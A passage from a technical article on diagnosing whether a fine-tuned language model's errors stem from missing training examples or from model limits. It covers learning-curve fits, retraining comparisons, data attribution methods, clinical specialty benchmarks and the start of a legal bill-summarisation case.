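For sub-skill A, this is 25/√n + 0.05. But a sub-skill with σ² = 0 and τ² = 25 would have the same curve, even though examples of any kind would improve it equally. Rolf and colleagues avoided this problem by varying both numbers.

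The floor is the most important part of the curve for telling a coverage gap from a limit, and also the hardest to estimate. At the sizes that developers can afford, the falling part of the curve usually dominates. Suppose a developer measures errors of about 40%, 34% and 30% with 25, 50 and 100 examples. Leaving aside the effect of general data, at least two curves would fit:

| Examples of the sub-skill | Floor of 20%: 0.2 + n_g^(−0.5) | No floor: 0.78 n_g^(−0.2075) |
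|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 50 | 34.1% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 1,600 | 22.5% | 16.9% |

The two curves differ by at most half a point over the range the developer measured, which is too little to detect. But with more data, the error rate would level off at a fifth on one curve and keep falling towards zero on the other.

Fits to real data have the same weakness. Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to models that predicted the star ratings in book reviews. For reviews of history books, the estimated floor was an average error of 0.41 stars, with a standard deviation of 0.003. For fantasy books, the estimate was nearly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.72, so it was almost uninformative.

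They also tested whether a small pilot sample could guide the collection of a larger one. They used ten different pilots, each with 2,500 reviews per genre, to estimate the mix of genres that would give the lowest error in the genre with the higher error. For a new training set as big as the pilot, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4%. For a set eight times as big, it ranged from 0.002% to 82%. On average, the recommended mixes still gave better results for the worse-off genre than equal shares did, but any one recommendation could be far from the best mix.

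In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried the same formula on a model that reads chest X-rays. The fit was very sensitive to small changes in the data, and one parameter had a standard deviation more than four times its value. They fitted straight lines instead, which describe the direction and rough size of an effect but don't level off at a minimum.

Another problem is that the formula cannot describe cases where extra data hurts. Rolf and colleagues found such a case in a collection of skin images from several studies. One study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all of its images showed harmless lesions. On images from the other studies, a model trained on all the data had an AUC of 0.890, while a model trained without SONIC had an AUC of 0.905.

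A fitted curve is most useful for planning. It can suggest whether a few hundred new examples should produce a visible change, but it can't show that a model has reached its limit.

### Comparing three training sets

A more direct test is to add some examples and see what happens. The developer fine-tunes the same base model on three versions of the dataset:

- the original dataset
- the original dataset plus k examples of the sub-skill
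- the original dataset plus k examples of other parts of the job

The developer needs the version with other examples because a larger dataset usually means more training, which can improve a model whatever the examples are about. Without that version, the developer might credit cardiology questions with an improvement that any medical questions would have produced. The two sets of extra examples should match in length, format and quality. If specialists wrote the cardiology questions and a language model wrote the others, the comparison would partly measure the effect of who wrote them.

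With k = 1,500, the invented sub-skills would have these error rates:

| Training set | Sub-skill A | Sub-skill B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| With 1,500 other examples | 29.7% | 29.7% |
| With 1,500 examples of the sub-skill | 14.7% | 28.2% |

A developer rarely needs to collect 1,500 examples to learn this much. With 300, A's error would fall to 19.9% and B's to 28.9%, already a large enough gap to tell them apart. A good starting point is enough new examples to roughly quadruple the existing number. If the dataset has almost none, the developer needs enough to cover the main kinds of question in the sub-skill.

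Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. Suppose that the error on the slice varies from run to run with a standard deviation of two points. With five runs per version, the difference between two versions has a standard error of

2 × √(2/5) ≈ 1.3 points.

The 15-point difference between the two kinds of extra examples for A would be clear. The 1.5-point difference for B could easily be chance, and the developer would need about 28 runs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. That many runs would seldom be worthwhile, since such a small gain wouldn't fix the problem. More runs also don't make up for a small test slice, because every run is tested on the same questions.

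| Effect on errors in the slice | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the sub-skill reduce them much more than other examples do | A coverage gap | Collect more examples of the sub-skill |
| Both kinds reduce them about equally | Too little training overall, or skills that carry over from other topics | Collect whichever examples are cheaper |
| Neither kind reduces them | A limit of the model, missing information or unsuitable examples | Have a specialist check the new examples, then try a stronger model |
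| Examples of the sub-skill increase them | Wrong answers, or new facts that disturb what the model already knew | Correct or remove the new examples |

The third result is the easiest to misread, because new examples can fail to help even when the model hasn't reached a limit. Their answers may be wrong, they may resemble the old examples too closely, or training may have been too short for the model to absorb them. Before concluding that the model has reached a limit, a developer should have specialists check a sample of the examples and should make sure the model can answer the new training questions. If it can't, it hasn't learned from them yet, and if it can but still fails on the test slice, it may have memorised the answers without learning the skill.

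An improvement is easier to interpret, but it shows that more data can fix the failure, not necessarily that a lack of data caused it. If fine-tuning had damaged the model's knowledge of cardiology, extra cardiology questions might restore it. Comparing the fine-tuned model's original score with the base model's score on the same slice would reveal such damage.

### Removing examples instead of adding them

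A developer who has no new examples can remove some of the existing ones and retrain. This costs less than collecting new examples, but it shows how much the model depends on the examples it already has, not whether more would help.

The two answers can differ a lot. Suppose a sub-skill has σ² = 2 and p = 0.5, like A, but already has 6,400 examples. Removing all but 100 of them would raise the error by about 17.5 points. Doubling them would lower it by only 0.7 points, because the model has already learned most of what it can from such examples.

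Partial removal is more informative when examples are scarce. If the developer removed half of A's 100 examples, A's error would rise from 30% to about 38%. Removing half of B's examples would raise B's error to about 31%. This test measures the slope of the learning curve just below the current number of examples. A steep slope suggests that more examples would help, though the developer has to assume that the curve doesn't suddenly flatten.

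If removing the examples has no effect, they may have been useless, or the model may have learned the same thing from other data. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers removed a rare kind of phrase, such as "a beautiful five days", from the training text. The models still learned to handle such phrases, apparently from related ones. In another experiment, however, models learned from direct examples but failed to generalise from indirect ones. A fine-tuned model may also have learned the sub-skill in its original training.

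Removal can also show that some data are harmful, as it did with the SONIC images. In the same experiment, when Rolf and colleagues removed a study from training, accuracy on that study's images fell, but removing studies with few cancers sometimes improved accuracy on studies with many. The effect of a group of examples therefore depends on which test cases the developer checks.

### Tracing errors to training examples

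Retraining would be unnecessary if a developer could start from a wrong answer and look up the training examples behind it. Data attribution methods try to do this. Many of them use influence functions, which estimate how a model's answer would change if one training example had been left out. For a training example z and a test question q, the estimate is

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. Its gradient, ∇L, describes how small changes to each weight would alter that loss. If the gradients for z and q point in similar directions, training on z also tends to improve the answer to q. H describes how the gradient of the training loss changes as the weights change, and dividing by it corrects for some weights being much more sensitive than others. A high score means the model should do worse on q if trained without z.

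Even a perfect version of this method would be of limited use for finding a coverage gap, because it ranks the examples already in the dataset, and the examples that would fill the gap are missing from it. It is better suited to finding bad examples, such as the summaries that taught a model to leave out sums of money.

In practice, the estimates are often unreliable. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with language models. H is also far too large to compute exactly, so developers use approximations. *Under the Influence* reports that the effect of leaving out a single example depends heavily on chance differences between training runs. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), estimates that take little compute have often matched the results of real retraining poorly, and a more exact method called MAGIC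 takes a lot of compute to apply to many test cases individually.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods with simpler methods on several practical tasks, and no method was best on every task. One task was to choose training examples that would improve an 8-billion-parameter model on a particular test.

| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Maths (GSM8K) | Hard reasoning (BBH) | Computing cost |
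|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 1× |
| Similar gradients | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 11× |
| Similar internal activations (RDS+) | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6× |

Choosing training examples by comparing gradients took eleven times as much compute as choosing them at random and did no better. Comparing the model's internal activations did slightly better on two of the tests, but no better in maths.

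Another task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 harmless ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, a method that compares activations scored 0.989 out of 1. When Jiao and colleagues added safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as polite refusals of harmful requests, its score fell to 0.585. A gradient method called LESS fell from 0.627 to 0.372. WildGuard, a model trained specifically to recognise unsafe text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. The attribution methods had trouble distinguishing examples that looked alike but taught the model opposite behaviour. A developer tracing missing sums would have the same problem, since a summary that includes the sums may look much like one that omits them.

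The methods did better at tracing facts. In a test designed so that matching words would not reveal the answer, gradient similarity put 62.6% of the supporting examples in its top 50, compared with 31.3% for keyword search. Comparing activations did practically as well as gradient similarity, at 62.5%.

Later work explains some of these failures. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. The TRAK method found about 90% of the right documents when the model had learned each fact from a single document, but less than 10% when it had learned each from 50. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions reduced TRAK's score almost to zero.

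This happened because only a few words in each document carried the fact, while the methods averaged over every word. The usual loss made this worse. If a model predicts a word with probability p, the gradient for that word contains a factor of 1 − p, so the words the model has learned best contribute almost nothing. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and scored each document only by its most influential words. The share of correct documents that the methods found then rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

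They also tested part of this repair, the change to the loss, on a separate set of facts by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining with eight seeds. Removing the documents ranked highest by the original version of TRAK lowered the model's accuracy on the facts by 8%, while removing those ranked highest after the change lowered it by 40%. This is good evidence that the improved method finds documents the model relies on. However, the answers in the invented-fact tests were single words, and each model learned only one kind of task, so the method may work less well on a paragraph of clinical advice. Keyword search also did well on the invented facts, because each one had a distinctive name.

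Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on small language models trained from scratch. They removed all the text with a particular feature, such as a grammatical construction, and checked whether the model still learned it. They then tested whether influence functions pointed to the removed text. The highest-ranked examples were relevant on average, but some did not contain the feature. A high score therefore makes an example worth reading but does not prove what the model learned from it.

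A developer who has found the influential examples still has to work out what to do with them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied whether four models would decline to answer unanswerable questions. They used influence scores to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, then retrained the models with those examples either deleted or given double weight. The effects were weak and inconsistent, sometimes went in the wrong direction, and were hardly better than those of doing the same to random examples. When they instead rewrote the answers in the selected examples, the models' behaviour changed strongly in the intended direction, and more than when they rewrote random examples.

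This suggests that a developer who traces missing sums to a set of summaries should try adding the sums before deleting the summaries. A fourth training set, with corrected answers and no new examples, would test this directly. It would also help show whether the errors come from too few examples or from poor ones.

A developer should compare any group of examples that an attribution method selects with random groups of the same size. Otherwise, if the model gets worse after the selected examples are removed, the developer can't tell whether that is because it lost important examples or because it had less data. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) includes this control, with a different random selection removed for each seed.

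### Groups that gain nothing from more of their own data

Some groups don't benefit from a larger share of the training data, even when they are rare or the model does badly on them. Alloula and colleagues trained models to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, cancerous skin lesions and toxic comments. For each attribute, such as a patient's age or the type of image, they divided the data into two groups. They fine-tuned on eleven mixtures, from 0% to 100% of one group, keeping the total number of examples the same.

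The chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not it had trained on any. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had never trained on images from there. None of the usual explanations, which were a group's rarity in the earlier training data, the model's initial accuracy on it, and an imbalance between positive and negative cases, consistently predicted which groups would benefit from being included in training. Initial accuracy correlated with the benefit in two of the three datasets, but not in the third.

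Alloula and colleagues propose the latent separation hypothesis instead. Before a model answers, it turns the input into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. If the representations of two groups overlap, the model treats their cases alike and learns about each group from examples of the other. If the representations are far apart, the model has to learn about each group separately.

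One example is a small model that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. Some digits are red and others green, but colour has nothing to do with the answer, and the two colours have similar representations. A model fine-tuned only on red digits does just as well on green ones. Low and high digits have more distinct representations, because the model has to recognise a digit to classify it as odd or even. Accuracy on high digits falls sharply when the fine-tuning data contain few of them.

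A theorem supports part of the hypothesis. It assumes a fixed internal representation, with fine-tuning changing only the final step that turns it into one of two answers. Among cases with the same correct answer, let ε be the largest difference between the two groups in how often their representations fall in any given region. This is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the groups are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If two models differ only in the mixture of groups in their fine-tuning data, then for either group

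change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

If ε is 0.05 and overall accuracy changes by half a point, changing the mixture can't change a group's accuracy by more than 10.5 points. Under the theorem, groups with similar representations can't be very sensitive to the mixture, but groups with different representations may or may not be.

The bound is also less certain in practice than in theory. The researchers measured the distance for each number in the representation separately and then averaged the results. Apart from sampling error, this method can only underestimate the distance the theorem requires. Small samples have the opposite effect and inflate the estimate. In the skin dataset, which had only 1,000 test images, even random groups appeared to differ by more than 0.25, so the bound allowed changes of over 50 points.

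The experimental evidence goes further than the theorem. The more separate two groups were, the more their results tended to depend on the mixture. For models that were fully fine-tuned or trained from scratch, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. Each dataset had only about 5 to 11 pairs of groups, so the individual figures are imprecise, but the direction was consistent. In one experiment, forcing a model to represent the groups more similarly eliminated its sensitivity to the mixture. But its overall accuracy also fell from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the result is only preliminary support for the hypothesis, and the method is not a useful treatment.

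The most practical test used two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images. The researchers first measured how separately the models represented different groups of X-rays. Groups defined by how the image was taken, such as from the front or the side, or with a portable or fixed scanner, were the most separate. Age came next, followed by ethnicity and gender. The researchers therefore predicted that balancing the fine-tuning data would matter most for the imaging groups. Balancing by view or procedure raised those groups' average accuracy by about three percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. Across all the groups, the correlation between separation and sensitivity to balancing was between 0.60 and 0.95. It was 0.78 when they fine-tuned CheXagent with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added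 weights.

These experiments redistributed a fixed number of examples. In the learning curve, n stayed the same while n_g changed, so a group whose errors did not respond has a σ² close to zero. More data could still reduce its errors through the second term, but the data wouldn't have to come from that group. In the comparison of three training sets, both kinds of extra examples would then help about equally. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, neurology questions improved a model's cardiology score as much as cardiology questions did. This fits the pattern, though they did not measure how separately the model represented the two subjects.

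All the tasks also had only two possible answers. The measure of separation compares cases that have the same correct answer, which are easy to find when every X-ray either shows fluid or doesn't. Two bills almost never have the same correct summary, and two clinical questions rarely have the same correct advice, so a developer would need another way to decide which cases to compare. Until someone tests such a measure on written answers, it could at most help a developer choose which sub-skills to test first by retraining the model.

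## A clinical case: questions from medical specialties

Suppose a clinical assistant answers questions about common conditions well but often gets allergy questions wrong. Studies have found similar differences between specialties in many general models, and some researchers blame a lack of training data. Those researchers didn't count the training data, though, and the cases in the weaker specialties may simply be harder.

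### Results that fit a coverage gap

The broadest comparison is *LiveMedBench* (February 2026), which covers 38 specialties. Its 2,756 real cases, in English and Chinese, come from four online medical communities where verified physicians reply. A program turned each physician's advice into criteria, about six per case, and an LLM judge used these to mark the answers of 38 models. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 39.2%. Models did consistently better in gastroenterology and emergency medicine than in oral surgery, paediatric surgery and allergy. According to the paper, this is probably because more training data exists on common conditions.

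Some of the specialty scores must be based on few cases. Gastroenterology had 375, urology 210 and psychiatry 205, which leaves an average of 56 for the other 35 specialties. Agreement between the models doesn't make up for this, because they all answered the same cases, and a few unusually hard ones in a specialty would lower every model's score there.

In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, Huang, Sun and Liu (2026) also found that models did worse in more specialised fields. They took ten prescriptions from each of ten specialties in the question bank of a Chinese pharmacy competition. The prescriptions contained 270 known problems, such as wrong doses and dangerous combinations of drugs. On average, five general models found 74% of the problems in respiratory medicine and 68% in neurology, but only 51% in paediatrics and 47% in oncology. Huang and colleagues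 suggest that training data contain plenty about common respiratory conditions and little about specialist care.

These figures are also imprecise because each specialty had only ten prescriptions. Kimi, the best model, found 22 of 27 problems in respiratory medicine and 16 of 28 in oncology. The 95% Wilson intervals are 63% to 92% and 39% to 73%, even if the problems are treated as independent. The models also had different weak areas. Pain management was among the weaker specialties on average, but it was DeepSeek's best, at 78%. If the other models scored lower there because they lacked data on pain management, then DeepSeek either had more of that data or needed less of it to do well.

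Rare diseases are a more extreme case. Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-RD*, searched the records of 1,000 hospital patients for rare diseases, and four medical students checked the results. This left 145 patients with 192 rare-disease diagnoses. The researchers gave five open models a list of each patient's symptoms and other findings and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, missed the right disease about 60% of the time, and the others missed it between 62% and 77% of the time.

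*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* cites this result as an example of models failing on knowledge that appears rarely in training text. But the study tested only rare diseases, so it doesn't show how often the same models would identify common diseases from the same kind of record.

### Common conditions don't always have more training data

If we judge how well training data covers a condition by how common the condition is, we assume that people write most about what doctors see most. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) tested a version of this assumption in *Diagnosing our datasets*. They chose 100 abbreviations from hospital notes and estimated how many documents in Dolma, a public collection of training text, used each one in its clinical sense. The correlation between an abbreviation's frequency in the notes and in Dolma was 0.15, which is weak enough that it could be due to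 chance.

| Abbreviation | Meaning | Uses in hospital notes | Documents in Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVSS | No fever, vital signs stable | 10,766 | 12 |
| EOMI | Eye movements intact | 179,351 | 875 |
| AFIB | Atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder | 82,950 | 111,475 |
| GBM | Glioblastoma, a brain cancer | 1,824 | 204,479 |

Glioblastoma appeared in far fewer notes than routine findings did, but researchers and journalists write about it often. They rarely write about patients whose vital signs are stable. Of the models Jia and colleagues tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet got AVSS ("afebrile, vital signs stable") right.

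On a separate set of abbreviations, a model's accuracy on a term did correlate with the term's estimated frequency in the training text, with coefficients from 0.56 to 0.72. This supports the idea that models do worse on what was rare in their training data. It also means that a developer should count the training examples of a condition instead of guessing their number from how common the condition is. However, abbreviations are only a small part of medical knowledge, and the notes came from one hospital.

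Even an accurate count doesn't show how much data is enough. Of four LLaMA models trained on the same text, the smallest interpreted 54% of the abbreviations correctly and the largest 71%. Fine-tuning a small model may therefore take more examples of a rare condition than fine-tuning a large one.

Counting by condition is fairly simple. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) searched a training corpus for the diseases named in two public tests. The corpus contained 194 of the 403 diseases in one test and 483 of the 1,337 in the other. The researchers then sorted each test's disease mentions into common, rare and unseen, using a rule they had fixed before training any model. The developer of the clinical assistant could sort allergy questions the same way and compare the error rates.

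The search counted keywords, so it would miss synonyms. "Rare" meant up to 3 appearances in one test and up to 30 in the other. A developer would do better to match synonyms and report the counts themselves.

### Rare cases may also be harder

Even if the assistant makes more errors on conditions with few training examples, those conditions may just be harder to diagnose. In the study by Eiz AlDin and colleagues, the patients whose diseases the models missed had fewer of the symptoms that reference works list for those diseases. The lists of patient findings also averaged 128 per patient, and many of these findings probably came from other illnesses. A specialist might have missed some of these diseases too, but the study didn't compare the models with physicians.

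The prescriptions differed in difficulty as well. Cancer treatment often combines several drugs, and children's doses depend on age and weight. Huang and colleagues also note that a written prescription leaves out information such as recent kidney tests. The missing information seems less likely to explain the missed problems, because pharmacists in the competition are expected to find them from the same text.

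Scores also depend on the kind of problem a prescription contains. The models found 78% of the errors in how to give a drug, such as by mouth or by injection, but only 41% of the cases where the drug didn't suit the diagnosis. A specialty with more of the harder problems would get a lower score even if the models had learned equally well about its drugs.

A developer can partly separate difficulty from coverage by having specialists rate how hard each question is, without telling them how many training examples there are. The error rates below are invented.

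| | Many training examples | Few training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward questions | 8% | 25% |
| Difficult questions | 30% | 47% |

Suppose that 80% of the questions about well-covered conditions are straightforward, but only 20% of those about poorly covered ones are. The overall error rates are then

0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 30% = 12.4%

0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 47% = 42.6%

The difference is about 30 points, but only 17 among questions of equal difficulty, so difficulty accounts for more than two fifths of it. The remaining 17 points are better evidence of a coverage gap, though specialists and models may find different questions hard.

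### Models that have the facts but misuse them

*Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026) compared how four Chinese models diagnosed 28 published cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage. Each model suggested three diagnoses from the patient's history, then chose a final one after receiving the examination and test results.

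| Model | COPD, final diagnosis | Rare disease, first choice from history | Rare disease, final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 | 89% | 36% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93% | 32% | 71% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 93% | 11% | 25% |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 82% | 7% | 29% |

A lack of information explains some of the early errors on the rare disease, since Doubao and DeepSeek improved greatly once they had the test results. But it can't explain most of the later errors, because Doubao correctly diagnosed 22 of the 28 patients while Kimi, given the same information, correctly diagnosed only 7.

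The researchers read the wrong answers and sorted the errors by type. For the rare disease, the most common error was ignoring negative evidence (34%), such as a test result that ruled out another disease, followed by missing a telling feature (23%). In 15% of the errors, the model identified signs of the rare disease but chose a more common diagnosis.

These results suggest that the models reasoned badly, but they don't rule out gaps in the training data. A model can use a negative test result only if it has learned which diseases that result rules out, and a model that has seen few cases of relapsing polychondritis may not have learned this. The categories describe what is wrong with an answer, and different causes in training could produce the same mistake. Giving the model the diagnostic criteria for the disease along with the case would help distinguish missing knowledge from poor reasoning.

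Besides being rarer, relapsing polychondritis can affect several organs and is harder to recognise than COPD, which mainly affects the lungs. A fairer comparison would include a rare disease with a simple presentation and a common disease with a complicated one.

*LiveMedBench* contains conflicting evidence on whether missing knowledge causes failures. GPT-4.1 reviewed the 100 lowest-scoring cases for each of the leading models and attributed 35–48% of the failures to neglect of the patient's details, 22–32% to applying guidelines too rigidly, and only about 0–8% to gaps in knowledge. Yet when the researchers let six models look up medical sources on new cases, all six improved, and the paper concludes that missing knowledge was a cause.

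The size of the improvement may help reconcile these findings. Retrieval raised the score of Qwen3-14B, a small model, from 8.7% to 15.5%, but it raised GPT-5.2's score only from 36.8% to 37.2%. Missing knowledge seems to matter much more for small models, which many developers fine-tune. These figures combine all the specialties, so they can't show why the models were weak in allergy.

### Failures that every model shares

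When several companies' models all fail at the same case, the task may still be within reach of current AI. In October, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) reported many such failures in *ClinEdge*. They gave 32 real cases, mostly in orthopaedics, to seven public AI systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Nearly all the cases came with medical images. A senior surgeon graded the answers, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades.

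The systems passed 21% of the time, and all seven failed on 11 of the 32 cases. The low pass rates partly explain this overlap, since all seven would still have failed on about six cases if every case had been equally hard and the systems had failed independently. The systems also made similar mistakes, which is stronger evidence that their failures were related. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option.

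Sharma and colleagues conclude that the systems had enough medical knowledge but misread images, trusted misleading histories and chose unsuitable plans. On one hip X-ray, all seven systems missed a second fracture. In another case, a 73-year-old woman had knee pain after a fall, three years after a knee replacement. Most systems diagnosed a fracture near the implant, though they disagreed about which bone it was in, and two recommended an unnecessary operation to replace the implant. In a case with no image, which described a harmless condition that sounded alarming, six of the seven systems recommended tests for serious disease.

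These could still be failures of coverage. Companies train their models on much of the same public text and images, so their models may lack the same information. A textbook describes the usual operation for a fracture, but a surgeon's reasons for not using it in a particular patient often stay in the hospital's records. Models that have learned only the usual operation will all tend to recommend it, which would explain why they choose the same wrong option. Sharma and colleagues say that the information needed to fix most of these failures "exists only in expert judgments about individual hard cases".

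The models would also fail together if they shared a limit, such as being unable to pick out faint lines in an image. The hip X-ray suggests a way to distinguish such a limit from missing training data. A developer could first show the model an enlarged view of the second fracture. If the model recognised the fracture there, its original mistake was failing to search the whole image. If not, the developer could describe the fracture in words and see whether the model chose the right treatment. If it did, examples of treatment decisions would be unlikely to help, and the model would need either annotated X-rays or better vision. Only training on annotated X-rays would show whether the missing examples were the cause.

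The failure rates don't apply to everyday questions, because the researchers chose cases they expected the models to get wrong. They also didn't test physicians on the same cases.

In *LiveMedBench*, the overlap between models' failures looks much smaller. For each pair of models, the researchers divided the number of cases in both models' worst 100 by the number in either. The average was 0.24, which means that two models typically shared about 39 of their worst 100 cases, compared with about 4 if they had failed at random. The researchers call this overlap low and take it as evidence that each model has its own weaknesses, but some cases were hard for most models here too.

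### What carries over to fine-tuned models

Most of these models are general-purpose, so their weaknesses aren't direct evidence about anyone's fine-tuning data, but a fine-tuned model may inherit them. If the base model does poorly on allergy questions and the fine-tuning examples also contain little about allergy, the weakness will probably remain.

General medical fine-tuning may not fix a particular gap. OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical version of Llama 3, listed the right rare disease in 26% of cases in *MIMIC-RD*, compared with 40% for the general Llama 3.3. Llama 3.3 is newer than the model OpenBioLLM started from, so fine-tuning may not have caused the difference. OpenBioLLM-70B scored 80% on the hospital abbreviations that Jia and colleagues tested, compared with 83% for its base model.

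Training on the missing material had a much larger effect. MeLLaMA-13B, a model trained further on hospital notes, interpreted 84% of the abbreviations correctly, compared with 61% for its base model. It did especially well on terms common in notes but rare online. The test abbreviations came from the same collection of notes, so the gain might be smaller at another hospital. Still, this is some of the best evidence here that missing data caused a failure, because the researchers had counts of the terms as well as results before and after training.

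The evidence is weaker for broad specialties. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, neurology questions helped with paediatrics as well as cardiology. The Llama model's paediatric score rose from 64.5% to 70.2% after training on paediatric questions, and to 71.7% after training on neurology questions. With only 90 paediatric test questions, the difference between those two results is about one question. Training on all six specialties together gave the best result, 74.1%. The pattern was similar when every specialty had the same number of training questions. In the comparison of three training sets, this would count against a gap specific to paediatrics. The model may mainly have learned how to answer medical exam questions.

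The subject of the examples may still matter. *M-QALM* (2024) examined medical questions that models answered better after fine-tuning, and found that similar examples in the training data could explain only about 60% of the improvement. Paediatrics is also a large field in which the base model already performed fairly well, while a rare disease may hardly appear in its original training data.

EyeGPT, an older model, shows how hard it can be to find the cause of a failure on a rare disease. In *EyeGPT for Patient Inquiries and Medical Education*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on about 82,000 eye-related examples. When they asked about morning glory syndrome, a rare birth defect of the optic nerve, the model misidentified it as "bilateral posterior superior temporal arcade spikes". It answered accurately when it could retrieve passages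 from outside sources.

Retrieval helped with rare diseases in general. Eye specialists scored the answers out of 20 for accuracy, clarity, trustworthiness and empathy combined.

| Version | Common diseases | Specialty diseases | Rare diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuned, with textbooks | 17.2 | 14.1 | 14.2 |
| Not fine-tuned, with textbooks | 15.7 | 12.9 | 14.7 |

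Textbooks raised the fine-tuned model's score by about four points on rare diseases and by one or one and a half on the others. With textbooks, the model did about as well on rare diseases without fine-tuning as with it. This suggests that the model could explain a rare disease when it had the facts, and that fine-tuning added little to that ability. *Assessing and Enhancing Large Language Models in Rare Disease Question-answering* (2024) also found that retrieval raised several open models' accuracy by an average of 8% on questions about 205 rare diseases.

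The correct answer about morning glory syndrome therefore makes a failure of reasoning unlikely, but it doesn't show where the missing knowledge should have come from. The EyeGPT researchers didn't report how many training examples mentioned the syndrome. There may have been none, or several that the model failed to learn from. They selected examples by searching for eye-related keywords, which could have excluded a syndrome whose name doesn't mention the eye. The base model might also have known the answer and lost it during fine-tuning. Finding out which happened would require counting the examples, asking the base model the same question, and training a new version with more examples of the syndrome.

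Outsiders can rarely do any of this for a product already in use. Leftdoctor GPT, the weakest model overall in Wang and colleagues' study, is a healthcare model that anyone can use through a public interface. It diagnosed 23 of 28 patients with COPD but only 8 of 28 with the rare disease, a difference too large to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the model with its base model or examine its training data, so they didn't establish the cause.

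A hospital that finds such a failure in its own tools needs to keep the exact input and the model version that produced the error. For a medical transcription tool, the input is the recording. If the tool writes the wrong drug name and the hospital has deleted the recording, nobody can tell whether the tool never learned the name or the doctor mumbled it.

### Sorting the assistant's failures

The clinical assistant's developer has access to the base model and the training data, so they can investigate further. Suppose the assistant gets 90 of 300 new allergy questions wrong. The developer applies checks one at a time and sets aside the failures each one explains.

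| Check | Failures explained | Failures left |
|---|---|---|
| Allergists find that the question lacks information or the answer key is wrong | 12 | 78 |
| The base model answers correctly | 14 | 64 |
| The assistant answers correctly with a relevant textbook passage | 35 | 29 |
| A stronger model answers correctly with the same passage | 18 | 11 |

The 14 questions that the base model got right may show damage from fine-tuning. The 35 that the assistant got right when given a passage are the most likely to reflect missing knowledge, and the developer can check how many training examples cover those conditions. For the next 18, the assistant had the facts but couldn't use them, so it may need worked examples of allergy cases or a stronger base model. The last 11 could reflect a limit that both models share or expertise missing from both models' training data.

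The order of the checks affects the counts, because a passage might also fix some of the questions that the base model answers correctly. A model can also answer the same question differently by chance. If the developer reran the 64 remaining questions with an irrelevant passage and the assistant got 6 right, only about 29 of the 35 corrections would be due to the textbook.

The 35 and the 18 need different training examples, so it would make sense to test them separately. Short questions and answers about neglected conditions might fix the first group, while the second would need full cases in which an allergist explains how each finding supports or rules out a diagnosis.

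## A legal case: sums of money in summaries of bills

A legal summariser may leave out sums of money because the summaries it trained on left them out too. This is more plausible than a lack of knowledge, which is unlikely because the sums are in the model's input.

### The BillSum dataset

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested GoalCover's legal example on BillSum, a public dataset that pairs bills with summaries. Kornilova and Eidelman (2019) collected 22,218 bills from the US Congress, dating from 1993 to 2018, and set aside 3,269 of them for testing. Another 1,237 test bills come from California. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service (CRS) wrote the summaries of the federal bills, and California's Legislative Counsel wrote those of the state bills.

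Kornilova and Eidelman kept only bills of 5,000 to 20,000 characters and limited the summaries to 2,000 characters. The congressional bills average about 1,400 words. Longer bills don't have much longer summaries, so their summaries have to leave more out.

One bill they print creates a grant programme for projects led by teachers. Its last section authorises $10,000,000 for each of the fiscal years 2017 through 2021. The official summary describes the grants in two sentences and doesn't mention the money. The summary of another bill, about women's business centres, does include a limit of $250,000 per project year, but the passage they print omits an exception that allows larger awards to centres that raise enough money elsewhere.

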